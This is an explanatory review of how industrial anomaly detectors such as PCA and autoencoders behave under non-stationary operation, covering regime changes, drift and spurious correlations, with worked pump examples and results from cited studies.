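# Distribution shift and spurious correlations in anomaly detection for non-stationary industrial processes

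## What does an anomaly detector in an industrial plant learn, and what makes a process non-stationary?

Anomaly detection in an industrial plant means automatically searching sensor and controller readings for signs of a fault or an attack. A plant's control system records flows, temperatures, pressures, tank levels and valve positions every few seconds or minutes. Operators can follow only a few key variables (Ji and Sun, 2022, *A Review on Data-Driven Process Monitoring Methods*), but software can score all the variables together and raise an alarm when they depart from their usual pattern.

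The approach grew out of quality control. Walter Shewhart, at Bell Telephone Laboratories, introduced the control chart, which plots one variable against limits that reflect its ordinary variation. In 1947 Harold Hotelling introduced T², a statistic that summarizes many variables and the relations between them in a single number. Melo, Câmara and Pinto (2024), in *Data-Driven Process Monitoring and Fault Diagnosis*, date its wide use in plants to the late 1980s, when computers became more available and engineers began to reduce the readings from many correlated sensors to a few underlying quantities.

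Modern detectors, including neural networks, work in the same basic way. An engineer collects readings from normal operation, which includes any permitted way of running the plant without a fault or attack, and fits a model to them. The model gives each new set of readings a score, which is higher the further the readings are from the training data. An alarm sounds when the score passes a chosen value, called the control limit.

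### Why the training data hold no faults

Industrial plants produce plenty of normal data but little fault data. *Autoencoder-Based Dempster-Shafer Decision-Making Framework for Intelligent Process Monitoring* (Ewuzie, Gunasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes labelled fault data as scarce, costly and often incomplete, because representative faults are rare and an expert has to label them. Ji and Sun note that even a good archive may not contain the next fault. A classifier has no category for a kind of fault missing from its training data, but a model of normal operation doesn't need examples of faults.

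Ji and Sun say that defining normal operation, and labelling the data accordingly, is usually the most important and time-consuming part of building an industrial monitor. If the training record leaves out some ordinary variation, the detector raises false alarms when that variation occurs. If the record contains unnoticed disturbances, the detector treats them as normal and misses them when they recur. Simulation avoids the problem because the researcher chooses when each fault begins, and most of the research has used simulations. In the five years of publications that Ji and Sun counted, only 12% of studies applied their method to a practical industrial process.

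### From readings to a score

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the easiest of the common methods to follow by hand. Many sensors in a plant are partly redundant. For example, when a pump speeds up, the flow and the motor current rise with it. PCA first standardizes each variable by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation. It then finds the weighted sum of variables that varies most across the training data, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. These weighted sums are the principal components. The engineer keeps the first few, usually enough to account for about 90% of the variance, and treats the rest as noise.

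For a new reading x, the model computes the values t₁ to tₐ of the components it has kept, and from these rebuilds an estimate x̂ of the full reading. Two scores follow:

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + tₐ²/λₐ

SPE = the sum, over all sensors, of (x − x̂)²

Here λ₁ is the variance of the first component in the training data, λ₂ is the variance of the second, and so on. T² measures distance from the centre within the learned pattern of variation. SPE, the squared prediction error (called Q in many papers), measures distance away from that pattern. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) gives a physical interpretation, in which T² follows variation within the known operating bounds and SPE responds to events that break the correlations in the model.

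For example, suppose a pump's speed and flow have a correlation of 0.95 in normal operation, and the model keeps one component, the direction in which both rise together. That component has a variance of 1.95, which leaves 0.05 for the other direction. If the data are Gaussian, 99% of normal readings have a T² below about 6.6, and 99% have an SPE below about 0.33. If speed and flow both climb to three standard deviations above their means, T² reaches 9.2 and SPE stays at zero. The pump is running unusually hard, but the flow still matches the speed. Now suppose speed is 1.5 standard deviations above its mean and flow is 1.5 below. Neither reading is unusual on its own and T² is zero, but SPE is 4.5, more than thirteen times its limit. A partly blocked line could produce such a reading.

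An autoencoder is a neural network that, unlike PCA, is not restricted to weighted sums. Its encoder compresses a reading into a shorter list of numbers, and its decoder tries to restore the original from that list. Islam and Carden (2026), in *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*, compress 52 variables into 32 numbers and train the network to minimize the average squared difference between input and output on normal data. For a new reading, that squared difference is the anomaly score, called the reconstruction error. SPE is the reconstruction error of PCA, so the methods differ mainly in the shapes they can fit, with PCA fitting a flat surface and the autoencoder a curved one. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) states the assumption behind both methods, that abundant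 normal data are easy to reconstruct and anomalies are harder. Training makes normal data easier to reconstruct but does not ensure that anomalies are harder.

A forecasting detector predicts the next reading from a short window of recent ones, and its anomaly score is the gap between prediction and measurement. *Online Sensor Fault Detection Using Machine Learning Algorithms* applies this to a laboratory batch reactor, with one model for the reactor, jacket and coolant temperatures. Because the prediction depends on recent readings, a temperature that is ordinary at one point in a batch can give a large error at another.

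Each of these models stores which values occur together and, if it is a forecaster, which values follow which. It does not store the reasons for these regularities, so it treats a relation guaranteed by physics the same as one that happened to hold during the training weeks.

### From a score to an alarm

Engineers usually set the control limit at a high percentile of the scores of normal data. At the 99th percentile, 1% of those scores lie above the limit by construction. A simpler option is to use a formula that assumes Gaussian data. For forecast errors, the three-sigma rule (flag anything more than three standard deviations from the mean) gives about 0.27% false positives under that assumption, according to *A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025).

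Plant data can be far from Gaussian. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built a PCA monitor for a simulated reactor and distillation column, using 3,040 half-minute samples of 34 measurements and eight controller outputs. Their training runs included random disturbances and periods of reduced throughput. The Gaussian formula gave a 99% limit of 42.1 for T², whereas the 99th percentile of the training scores was 67.9. They used the larger figure, which reduces false alarms but means that a fault has to push T² about 60% higher to trigger an alarm.

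Limits set from training scores tend to come out too tight, because a model fits the samples that trained it a little better than fresh ones. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (2025) splits the normal record for this kind of reason, using one part to fit the model and another to set the limits. A limit generally stays fixed once set, and most of the papers that *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) screened use a constant one.

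The false alarm rate is the share of normal samples that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of faulty samples that it flags. A plant that scores its sensor set once a minute computes 1,440 scores a day, so a false alarm rate of 1% produces about 14 false alarms a day. Separate T² and SPE charts, each with its own 1% rate, can nearly double that number. Vyas and Mercangöz confirm a fault only after three consecutive samples exceed the limit. At a 1% rate, normal data would meet that rule about once in a million samples if successive scores were independent. But a reading usually resembles the one before it, so samples over the limit cluster and the rule prevents fewer false alarms than that. The rule also delays every genuine alarm by at least two samples.

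Two further measures appear throughout the research. F1 combines the detection rate, which machine-learning papers call recall, with precision, the share of alarms that are genuine. It is their harmonic mean, so a low value of either drags it down. F1 also depends on how common faults are. Take 10,000 samples of which 100 are faulty, and a detector with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. It raises 80 genuine alarms and 99 false ones, for an F1 of 0.57. If half the samples were faulty, the same detector would have an F1 of 0.88. (Many published F1 figures on attack data also rest on point-adjusted scoring, which counts a whole attack as found once the detector flags a single sample of it.)

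AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no control limit. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty sample scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A detector can have a good AUROC and still raise too many false alarms to be usable. In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, Wen and Chen (2026) planted artificial disturbances in roughly 1% of the hourly readings of 12 building electricity meters. One forecasting method reached an AUROC of 0.70, yet only about 7% of the readings it flagged were disturbances. Roughly that percentage is expected when the control limit sits at the 95th percentile and 99 readings in 100 are normal.

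### The test beds

Plant owners are reluctant to share data, so the same few public test beds recur across the research. One is Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working water treatment plant in Singapore. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues) describes an 11-day run of the plant's six treatment stages, with seven days of normal operation and four with staged attacks. The dataset records 51 sensors and actuators every second. The *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page of iTrust, the research centre that owns the plant, lists 41 attacks, while *Using datasets from industrial control systems for cyber security research and education* (Lin, Verwer and colleagues, 2020) counts 36. The plant started empty, so the data labelled normal begin with a start-up.

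The same university's Water Distribution test bed (WADI) has 123 sensors and actuators. Its data cover 14 days of normal operation and two days containing 15 attacks. SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* page records that in 2019 the team removed readings from periods when the plant had been unstable, which revised what counted as normal.

The Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms (BATADAL) was a competition on simulated data. Its fictional town has a water network of 388 nodes, seven tanks and 11 pumps, with a layout based on a real medium-sized system.

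The Eastman Chemical Company developed the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with a reactor, condenser, separator, compressor and stripper. *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) describes the standard version, which has 52 variables (41 measurements and 11 manipulated variables) and 21 faults, each beginning eight hours into its test run. An extended simulator adds further ways of running the plant. Islam and Carden use three of them, which make the two products in mass ratios of 50/50, 90/10 and 10/90.

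### What makes a process non-stationary

A limit at the 99th percentile gives a 1% false alarm rate only while new normal readings come from the same distribution as the readings used to set it. *Multi-Condition Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a process as stationary if the joint distribution of its values at any set of times stays the same when all those times move by the same amount, and non-stationary otherwise. *One or two things we know about concept drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) proves an equivalent condition for data streams, that the distribution drifts exactly when the data and the time of observation are statistically dependent. For example, the distribution of cooling water temperature drifts if knowing that it is February helps to predict the temperature. Any resulting difference between the data used to train a detector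 and the data it processes in use is a distribution shift.

A non-stationary process can still be operating normally. For example, a process that repeats a cycle has statistics that vary through the cycle, and *Towards Universal Representation-Based Process Control* (2026) treats such operation as both stable and non-stationary.

Many of the changes are deliberate. Producers adjust the load as prices and regulations change, alter feed rates and setpoints (the target values that controllers hold), and switch between product grades. Each permitted way of running the plant is an operating regime. Ji and Sun regard transitions between regimes as the hardest part of monitoring such a plant, because the averages of some variables keep changing until the plant settles.

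Other changes come in with the materials or build up in the equipment. *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* (2026) simulates several of these in one batch process. Each raw-material lot shifts a run of consecutive batches, in a random direction for each variable. Fouling (deposits on equipment surfaces) or an ageing catalyst slowly pushes every variable in one direction over the whole campaign. Sensors also drift, so their readings change even when the plant does not. Seasons bring back earlier distributions, which Hinder and colleagues call recurring drift. Retuning a controller changes how the valves respond to the same measurements.

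In a working plant, slow and sudden changes overlap. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026) studies a sintering plant at a large Chinese steelworks, where fine ore is fused into lumps on a moving belt. The paper tracks drift with maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions. Even with start-ups and shutdowns excluded, this distance grew over time, with several abrupt spikes.

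### Changed inputs and changed mechanisms

In a heat exchanger that warms a liquid with steam, higher production changes the inputs. More liquid flows through and the outlet temperature may fall, but the relation between flow, steam and outlet temperature stays the same. When deposits build up on the metal, the same flow and steam give a cooler outlet. This fouling changes a mechanism, the process by which a variable's direct causes determine its value.

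Let Y be the outlet temperature and X its direct causes. The joint distribution factors as P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X). New inputs change P(X), and a new mechanism changes P(Y | X). Hinder and colleagues call the first change virtual drift and the second real drift, in a setting where a model has to predict Y as a label. An anomaly detector has no label to predict. It receives X and Y together as one list of readings, and either change can appear as a departure from the training data.

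A change of product grade can be of either kind. In the synthetic benchmark, one setting controls how much the grades differ. At its maximum, each cause acts on the product in only one grade, so a change of grade switches mechanisms on and off. The recorded data do not include the grade.

Both inputs and mechanisms can change during normal operation or because of a fault. The inputs change when the load rises, which is normal, and when the feed is contaminated, which is a fault. Similarly, a mechanism can change because the catalyst is fresh or because a pipe has cracked. Fouling starts as ordinary wear and becomes a fault at a point that somebody at the plant has to choose.

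## What happens inside a detector when the operating regime changes?

A pump with two sensors illustrates the problem. One sensor measures the load L, as a percentage of the pump's rating, and the other measures the flow F, in cubic metres per hour. During the training weeks, the load setpoint is 50, and L varies around it with a standard deviation of 5. The flow depends on the load through F = 2L + e, where e is noise with mean zero and standard deviation 1. All the variation is Gaussian, and the numbers are illustrative.

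An engineer could set control limits on the load itself at 37.1 and 62.9, since 99% of training loads lie within 50 ± 12.9. The engineer could also check the relation between load and flow by computing F − 2L, which equals the noise e. In training, 99% of its values lie within ±2.6.

Demand rises, and the operators move the setpoint to 65. The spread stays the same. The upper limit of 62.9 is now below the average, so the load check flags about 66% of normal samples, up from 1%. The check on F − 2L still flags 1%, because the pump still delivers two units of flow per unit of load.

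At one score a minute, the load check now raises more than 950 false alarms a day. Requiring three consecutive samples over the limit hardly helps, because if successive samples were independent, the load check would still raise an alarm about seven samples after the change, on average. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) describes the outcome as persistent false alarms, which continue until somebody refits the model.

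Changes of this size are realistic. *A hierarchical multimode dynamic process monitoring scheme*, by Wang, Li and Qin, lists the setpoints for four regimes of the Tennessee Eastman process. Two of them make almost the same product mix, but the production setpoint is 57% higher in one (36.04) than in the other (22.89). The reactor temperature setpoint also differs, while the reactor pressure and tank levels stay the same.

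### The same change in T² and SPE

PCA produces nearly the same two checks from the data alone. Load and flow have a correlation of 0.995 in training, so the first component, in which both rise together, has a variance of 1.995 and the second has 0.005. If the model keeps only the first component, T² measures how far the pump has moved along the usual line, and SPE depends only on F − 2.01L. After the setpoint moves, T² exceeds its limit in 66% of normal samples and SPE in about 1%.

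T² is less sensitive to a shift in a single component when the monitor keeps more components. Vyas and Mercangöz keep 23 components out of 42 variables. If a change of regime moved just one of them by three standard deviations, a Gaussian 99% limit would flag only about 14% of normal samples, because the limit is set high enough to allow for ordinary variation in the other 22. But a change of regime usually moves many components, and their contributions to T² add up.

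SPE can also fail during normal operation, so it isn't safe to ignore T² and rely on SPE alone. Suppose the load climbs by 3 points a minute on its way to 65 and the flow lags a minute behind. F is then 6 units below 2L, or six standard deviations of the noise, although the relation holds before and after the move. Ng lists start-ups, shutdowns and grade changes as operations in which both statistics are prone to false alarms, in *Overcoming False Positives (Type-I Errors) While Monitoring of Transient Operations*.

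SPE also depends on the type of model. In *SPECTRA*, Sharma and Bhowmik (2026) simulate a vibrating structure and note that SPE may exceed its limit when the operating regime changes, even without damage. They use kernel PCA, which measures how similar each new reading is to the training readings, and this similarity falls towards zero with distance. The model can therefore rebuild little of a reading that is far from all the training data, so SPE rises. This would happen even if the reading lay exactly on an extension of the old line.

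### Pooling the regimes hides faults

Training on both regimes together removes almost all of the false alarms. With equal amounts of data from setpoints 50 and 65, the mean load is 57.5 and the standard deviation is √(5² + 7.5²), or about 9, so the 99% limits become roughly 34 and 81.

Then, with the setpoint back at 50, a control fault drives the load to 70. That is four standard deviations above the setpoint, but well inside the pooled limits. If the load varies around 70 with its usual spread, limits set for the regime at 50 flag 92% of the faulty samples, and the pooled limits flag less than 2%. The pooled limits are too wide partly because they come from a Gaussian formula, and the pooled data have two humps. Setting the limits at percentiles of the pooled data narrows them to about 38 and 77, but 70 is still inside them.

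The check on F − 2L doesn't help here, because the pump really is running at 70 and delivering about 140. (It would help if the load sensor were wrong. A sensor reading 70 on a pump running at 50 would put F − 2L at about −40.)

Islam and Carden measured this second failure on the Tennessee Eastman process. They trained one autoencoder on pooled normal data from three regimes and a separate one for each regime. To imitate an attack, they moved the process to the wrong regime without signalling the change to the detectors. The pooled autoencoder flagged 2 of 9 such runs, and the regime-specific ones flagged all 9. The gap was smaller on the simulator's standard faults, with an F1 of 0.464 for the pooled model and an average of 0.532 for the regime-specific ones.

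The pooled model behaved as trained on the nine runs, because its training set included normal data from every one of those regimes. If the plant had scheduled the changes, all nine alarms from the regime-specific models would have been false. Whether an alarm is correct depends on which regime the plant is supposed to be in, and the sensor readings alone may not be enough to determine that.

### Larger variance, slow drift and changed relations

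The table shows the share of normal samples that each check on the pump flags after changes other than a moved setpoint, with the limits from the original training data.

| Change | Flagged on L | Flagged on F − 2L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Setpoint moves to 65 | 66% | 1% |
| Standard deviation of the load doubles to 10 | 20% | 1% |
| Standard deviation of the noise doubles to 2 | 1% | 20% |
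| Setpoint creeps up to 55, then 60 | 6%, then 28% | 1% |
| Flow meter drifts to read 1, then 2, then 3 too high | 1% | 6%, then 28%, then 66% |
| Thicker liquid, so that F = 1.9L + e | 1% | 98% |

A change in variance can cause false alarms even when every average stays the same. Under slow drift, the false alarm rate rises gradually from 1% to 6%, and an operator could easily attribute the increase to a poor model.

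The flow meter row shows that a tight check has the drawback of being sensitive to small drifts. A drift of 3 units is only 3% of the average flow and would barely register on the flow's own limits, but it degrades the check on F − 2L as much as a 15-point setpoint change degrades the check on load.

In the last row the mechanism itself has changed. The plant has switched to a permitted product that is harder to pump, and the check that survived the new setpoint now flags almost everything. A worn impeller could produce the same readings. Some methods monitor relations like F − 2L on purpose, and they depend on the mechanism staying the same. (A relation that held only by coincidence can break even when no mechanism changes.)

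Recomputing the means and standard deviations in the new regime can still leave many false alarms, even though it should undo a pure change of level. Zhang, Zhou and Chen (2020), in *Monitoring multimode processes*, simulated eight variables driven by three hidden sources. They fitted PCA in one regime and applied it in another, after standardizing the new readings with normal data from the new regime. Over 1,000 repetitions, the false alarm rate averaged about 44%, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points.

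They attribute this to the model forgetting the earlier regime. However, their two regimes differ only in the average levels of the sources. The spreads and the weights that turn sources into readings are identical, so exact standardization would have removed the difference. Small errors in the new means and scales seem a likelier cause, since the simulated noise is tiny and the SPE limit is therefore tight.

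### Which components react

Tveten worked out which component of a PCA model reacts most to a given change in *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?* (2019). For two correlated Gaussian variables, Tveten compares each component's distribution before and after the change using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and approaches 1 as their overlap disappears.

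Suppose the two means shift by μ₁ and μ₂, in units of their training standard deviations, and the correlation is ρ. Tveten proves that the minor component, the one with less variance, reacts more strongly exactly when

(μ₁ − μ₂)² > μ₁μ₂(4/|ρ| − 2)

For the pump's new setpoint, the shifts are 3.00 and 2.99. The left side is about 0.0002 and the right side is about 18, so the major component reacts more, which agrees with the T² result. When only one mean shifts, as with the drifting flow meter, the right side is zero and the minor component always reacts more.

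The minor component also reacts more when one variance increases. The same is true when the correlation changes, unless it reverses sign and becomes stronger. In simulations with 20 and 100 variables, the components with the least variance were the most sensitive on average, but the results varied a lot with the specific correlations and the specific change.

Tveten's process has a single normal regime. Bette, Schreckenberg and Guhr (2023), in *Sensitivity of Principal Components to System Changes in the Presence of Non-Stationarity*, extend the method to processes with several. Among other cases, they simulate a system of 20 variables with three or seven normal regimes that differ in their means, standard deviations or correlations. They then introduce a change in the same property and measure in two ways how visible it is in each principal component.

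If the monitor is given the regime the system should be in, the measure is the distance between the changed system and that regime. Otherwise, it is the distance between the changed system and the average of all the regimes, from which Bette and colleagues subtract the distance between that average and the farthest normal regime. The subtraction works like raising the control limit until no normal regime can trigger an alarm, so it generalizes the pooled pump example.

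Knowing the regime made changes easier to detect in every component, and the gain was generally largest in the minor ones, which are the most useful for detection. Without that knowledge, some changes were still detectable in the minor components when there were three related regimes that differed in correlation, but none were detectable in any component when there were seven regimes. This is a severe test because the subtraction allows no false alarms from any regime, and a limit that tolerated 1% would keep a little more sensitivity. The simulation is optimistic, however, in assuming that the monitor always identifies the regime correctly.

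Bette and colleagues also tried the method on real traffic, using one-minute vehicle counts from 35 points on the Cologne orbital motorway in 2015. They treated Mondays to Thursdays as normal and a Sunday as the anomaly, and divided the day into five periods with different traffic patterns. When the method accounted for these periods, some components were consistently different on the Sunday. Without them, no component differed on average, although single hours sometimes stood out. The test used one randomly chosen workday and one Sunday, so it is more an illustration than a measurement of how well the method works.

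### What deep detectors add

Neural networks usually receive inputs scaled using the training data. *A Multi-Step Comparative Framework for Anomaly Detection in IoT Data Streams* (2025) gives the common min-max formula, which subtracts the training minimum and divides by the training range. If the pump's training loads ran from 35 to 65, every scaled training value lies between 0 and 1. After the setpoint moves to 65, about half the new values are above 1. The textbook *Physics-based Deep Learning* (2021) warns against expecting a network trained on inputs from 0 to 1 to work on inputs from 27 to 39.

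Dividing by the training standard deviation can greatly exaggerate changes in a sensor that hardly moved in training. In the setpoints that Wang and colleagues list, the recycle valve is at 1 in three regimes and at 77.62 in the fourth. *ExCal* (2026), a detector for multi-sensor data, divides by the training standard deviation or by 0.001, whichever is larger. If the valve had stayed exactly at 1 throughout training, opening it to 77.62 would produce a scaled deviation of more than 76,000. *ExCal* deliberately allows large values because movement in a previously constant channel may well be a fault, but here it would be a permitted change of regime.

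A network's behavior on inputs outside its training range depends on how it is built. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so the whole network is made of linear pieces. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that the outermost piece extends without end because there are no data beyond the edge of the training set to create further pieces.

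*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that PCA can reconstruct readings perfectly at any distance from the training data, as long as they lie along the kept components. For example, if the kept component follows F = 2L, where F is a pump's flow and L is its load, a load of 200 with a flow of 400 has zero reconstruction error. PCA monitoring also uses T², which measures distance along the kept components, but an autoencoder scored only on reconstruction error has no equivalent.

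They then trained small ReLU autoencoders on two-dimensional data. With a single cloud of 100 points, the network reconstructed an area well outside the cloud with less error than much of the cloud itself. With two clouds, there was a low-error area between them, the same problem that arises when regimes are pooled. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off at both ends, prevented the low-error area outside the single cloud but still gave low errors between the two clouds. In a larger network trained on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, Bouman and Heskes found an artificial image resembling none of these digits that had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any normal image was 8.47. Whether such areas appeared depended on the random starting weights, and they sometimes vanished and returned from one pass through the training data to the next.

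There is also evidence for the opposite behaviour. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) finds that, as inputs move away from the training data, predictions often converge to a constant close to the best guess the network could make without any input. An autoencoder that did this would return roughly the average training reading, and its error would grow with distance from the training data. It would raise false alarms at the pump's new setpoint even though F still equals 2L plus noise. *CANDI* (2026) reports excessive false positives from pretrained reconstruction detectors under distribution shift.

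Two networks trained on the same record could therefore respond to the same new regime in opposite ways, and which response to expect cannot be predicted from normal training data alone. Removing the effect of the regime from the inputs first only partly solves this problem. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) uses regression to correct readings from simulated aircraft engines for operating regime, but the leftover regime effects were still the main source of error in the datasets with several regimes.

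## How do spurious associations arise in normal data, and how do they cause false alarms?

Unlike F = 2L, some relations that a detector learns hold only because of conditions during the training weeks, and these can break while the pump is working properly.

Suppose the plant runs at a higher load L by day, when the weather is warmer, and the monitor also records the ambient temperature A in degrees Celsius. During the training weeks, A = 20 + 0.4(L − 50) + u, where u is noise with a standard deviation of 1. Load and ambient temperature then have a correlation of about 0.89, although neither affects the other. Later, the plant's managers move the high-load operation to the night, when electricity is cheaper. One night L is 60 and A is 15. The fitted relation predicts 24 degrees at that load, so the residual is nine standard deviations and an alarm sounds, although the plant has no fault.

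A load of 60 and an ambient temperature of 15 are each ordinary on their own. The load is inside its control limits, and 99% of ambient temperatures in training lay between 14.2 and 25.8. But if the night load varies around 60 with its usual spread, and the night temperature varies independently around 15 with a standard deviation of 1, the check on load and temperature together flags 99.8% of normal night samples.

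PCA raises the same false alarm even when nobody specifies the relation. In a model of load, flow and ambient temperature, the first component explains 95% of the variance, so the usual rule of retaining 90% keeps only that component. At a load of 60, a flow of 120 and an ambient temperature of 15, the squared prediction error (SPE) is 11.8, above its 99% limit of 0.94, while T² is only 0.4.

A spurious association is a statistical relation between two variables that does not reflect a direct effect of one on the other and may not hold when the regime changes. Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, explains such relations with a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Two variables can be statistically dependent because a path connects them in the graph, even if the arrows along that path do not lead from one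 to the other.

Some spurious associations are harmless. Two thermometers in the same tank agree because both respond to the liquid, although neither affects the other. Their agreement holds in every regime, so a disagreement suggests that a sensor is failing. Cho leaves open whether a predictor should drop all spurious dependencies or only the unstable ones, but it is the unstable ones, which change between regimes, that cause false alarms.

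### How these relations get into the record

In the pump example, the time of day is a hidden common cause, or confounder. It affects load through the working day and ambient temperature through the sun. If the monitor recorded the hour and compared only samples from the same hour, load would no longer help predict ambient temperature. But many common causes have no sensor. An unmeasured change in the raw material can raise both a reactor's temperature and the pressure drop across a downstream filter, and the two will move together until the supplier changes.

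Staff rotas also create spurious associations. Suppose technicians recalibrate a gas analyser every Monday morning, just as operators restart a dryer after the weekend. The analyser reading and the dryer temperature jump together each week. The association lasts until somebody moves the calibration to Thursday, and the control system may not record that change.

Pooling several regimes creates associations between variables that are unrelated within each one. Suppose the recipes for the pump's two setpoints, 50 and 65, specify feed temperatures of about 40 and 46 degrees respectively, with a standard deviation of 1. Load and feed temperature are independent within each regime, but their correlation is 0.79 in an equal mixture of the two. If the plant then adopts a third recipe, with the load at 65 and the feed at 40 degrees, a Gaussian 99% limit on the pooled relation flags about half of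 the normal samples.

Series that drift tend to correlate, whatever causes the drift. If two readings each rise steadily over the training record by six times the standard deviation of their own noise, their correlation is 0.75. One might be rising because of deposits in a heat exchanger, and the other because a pH probe is ageing. Cleaning the exchanger returns the first reading to its starting value, while the probe keeps drifting. The probe's reading is then about four residual standard deviations from the value predicted by a linear fit to the training record.

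Engineers usually train on a clean stretch of the record, and selecting it can itself create a correlation. Suppose feed impurity and reactor temperature vary independently, and product quality depends on their sum, with each measured in standard deviations from its mean. The engineer keeps only the samples in which the sum lies between −1 and 1, about half of the record. In those samples, impurity and temperature have a correlation of −0.73, because a batch with high impurity met the specification only when the temperature was low. Cho calls a variable such as quality, which two others both affect, a collider, and notes that nobody can separate the effect of this selection from a real effect without the excluded samples. The correlation has some use here, because samples that break it are off-specification. It causes false alarms once the plant starts making a grade that tolerates more impurity.

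Controllers create associations by design. A ratio controller that feeds two reactants in fixed proportion gives their flows a correlation near 1, but the proportion changes with the recipe. A level controller opens the outlet valve when more liquid enters a tank, so inflow and valve position move together until someone retunes the controller or switches to manual control.

The level controller also hides the direct effect of inflow on the level, so the recorded level hardly moves. Cho gives a minimal example in which one variable affects another along two paths that cancel out, leaving the two variables uncorrelated. If the valve opens fully at a high but permitted load, the level starts to follow the inflow, and a detector trained on a flat level may raise a false alarm.

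### False links when mechanisms change

Pooled records also cause errors in methods that try to separate direct effects from indirect ones. Causal discovery estimates a causal graph from recorded data. One family of algorithms starts with a link between every pair of variables, then removes a link if the pair is independent when some set of other variables is held fixed. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2015) showed in *Discovery and Visualization of Nonstationary Causal Models* that this procedure leaves false links when several mechanisms change together.

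Their example is a chain of four variables. In a plant, a steam valve could affect a heater's temperature, which affects a reactor's temperature, which affects the product's concentration. Suppose a change of regime alters both the mechanism that sets the heater's temperature and the one that sets the concentration. The regime is now a common cause of the two, so they stay dependent even when the valve and the reactor temperature are held fixed, and the algorithm keeps a false link between them.

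The graph also keeps a false link between the valve and the concentration. Blocking the chain between them requires holding the heater or reactor temperature fixed. But at a given heater temperature, the valve's position helps reveal the regime, which affects the concentration. A monitor that watched every link in this graph would therefore track two relations that depend on the mix of regimes in the training data.

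Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes*, tested a correction that adds the regime label, or simply the time, to the analysis as an extra variable. They simulated graphs of six variables in which four to six mechanisms changed, with 600 to 1,500 samples and 100 repetitions of each set-up. The standard method found about as many true links as the corrected one but added many false ones.

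On real data, the correction removed 16 links from a graph of 25 brain regions, five from a graph of ten Hong Kong stocks and 63 from a graph of 80 US stocks. Nobody knows the true graph in these cases, so the simulations are the stronger evidence that the removed links were false. (Algorithms that try to recover a plant's true graph need more than this one correction.)

### Why normal data alone make it worse

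A model trained only on normal data can rank relations by how tightly they hold, but not by how important they are. The pump's load accounts for 99% of the variance in flow and 80% of the variance in ambient temperature, so both relations look worth keeping. A classifier given a few labelled leaks and a few labelled nights of heavy running could learn that leaks break the relation between load and flow, and that the relation between load and temperature can break harmlessly, but a detector trained only on normal data has neither kind of example.

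Testing the detector on more normal data from the same weeks does not expose the problem, because the coincidence holds there too and the false alarm rate comes out at the intended 1%. Collecting a longer record from the same schedule only makes the estimate of the coincidence more precise. Cho illustrates the general point with two systems. In one, a cause acts through two intermediate variables, and in the other it acts through only one. The relation between cause and outcome has exactly the same distribution in both, so no amount of data on the cause and outcome alone can tell the systems apart. Records from several regimes can help, and invariance methods rely on them.

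Labelled faults are no guarantee either, since classifiers also exploit coincidences in their training data.

### How the same association hides a fault

Suppose a leak just before the flow meter lowers the flow reading by 6 units, which is 6 standard deviations of the noise. A PCA model of load and flow alone has an SPE limit of about 0.033 and flags almost every leaking sample. If the model also includes ambient temperature, SPE also measures deviations from the much looser relation between load and weather, and its limit rises to 0.94. The model then flags only about 5% of the leaking samples.

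The spurious association causes this loss. If ambient temperature had been unrelated to load, the first component would have explained only two-thirds of the variance. The engineer would then have kept a second component, and SPE would still have measured little besides F − 2L. Because of the association, adding the temperature sensor causes a false alarm during heavy running at night and hides a leak during the day.

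### Evidence that detectors use the wrong features

Most of the direct evidence comes from images, where a researcher can compare the pixels that produced an anomaly score with the pixels that show the defect. Researchers call a right answer reached from the wrong cues a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading its questioners' faces (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

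Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, looked for the effect in three detectors: one based on distance from the training images, an autoencoder, and a network that measures distance in its own learned features. They tested partly on MVTec, a set of photographs of industrial products in which annotators have marked the defective pixels. For each detector, they traced the anomaly score back to individual pixels and measured the overlap with the marked defect. Their Clever Hans score is the AUROC minus this overlap, both on a scale of 0 to 100.

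For photographs of bottles, the autoencoder had an AUROC of 95.0 and a Clever Hans score of 69.1. The Clever Hans score is the AUROC minus an overlap, so the overlap was only about 26. One bottle had a large contamination in the middle, but its anomaly score came from fine details in the outer part. For zippers, the feature-based network responded mostly to the border between the fabric and the white background, although the defect was an opening in the zipper. These cases are more persuasive than the Clever Hans scores, because AUROC and overlap are on different scales.

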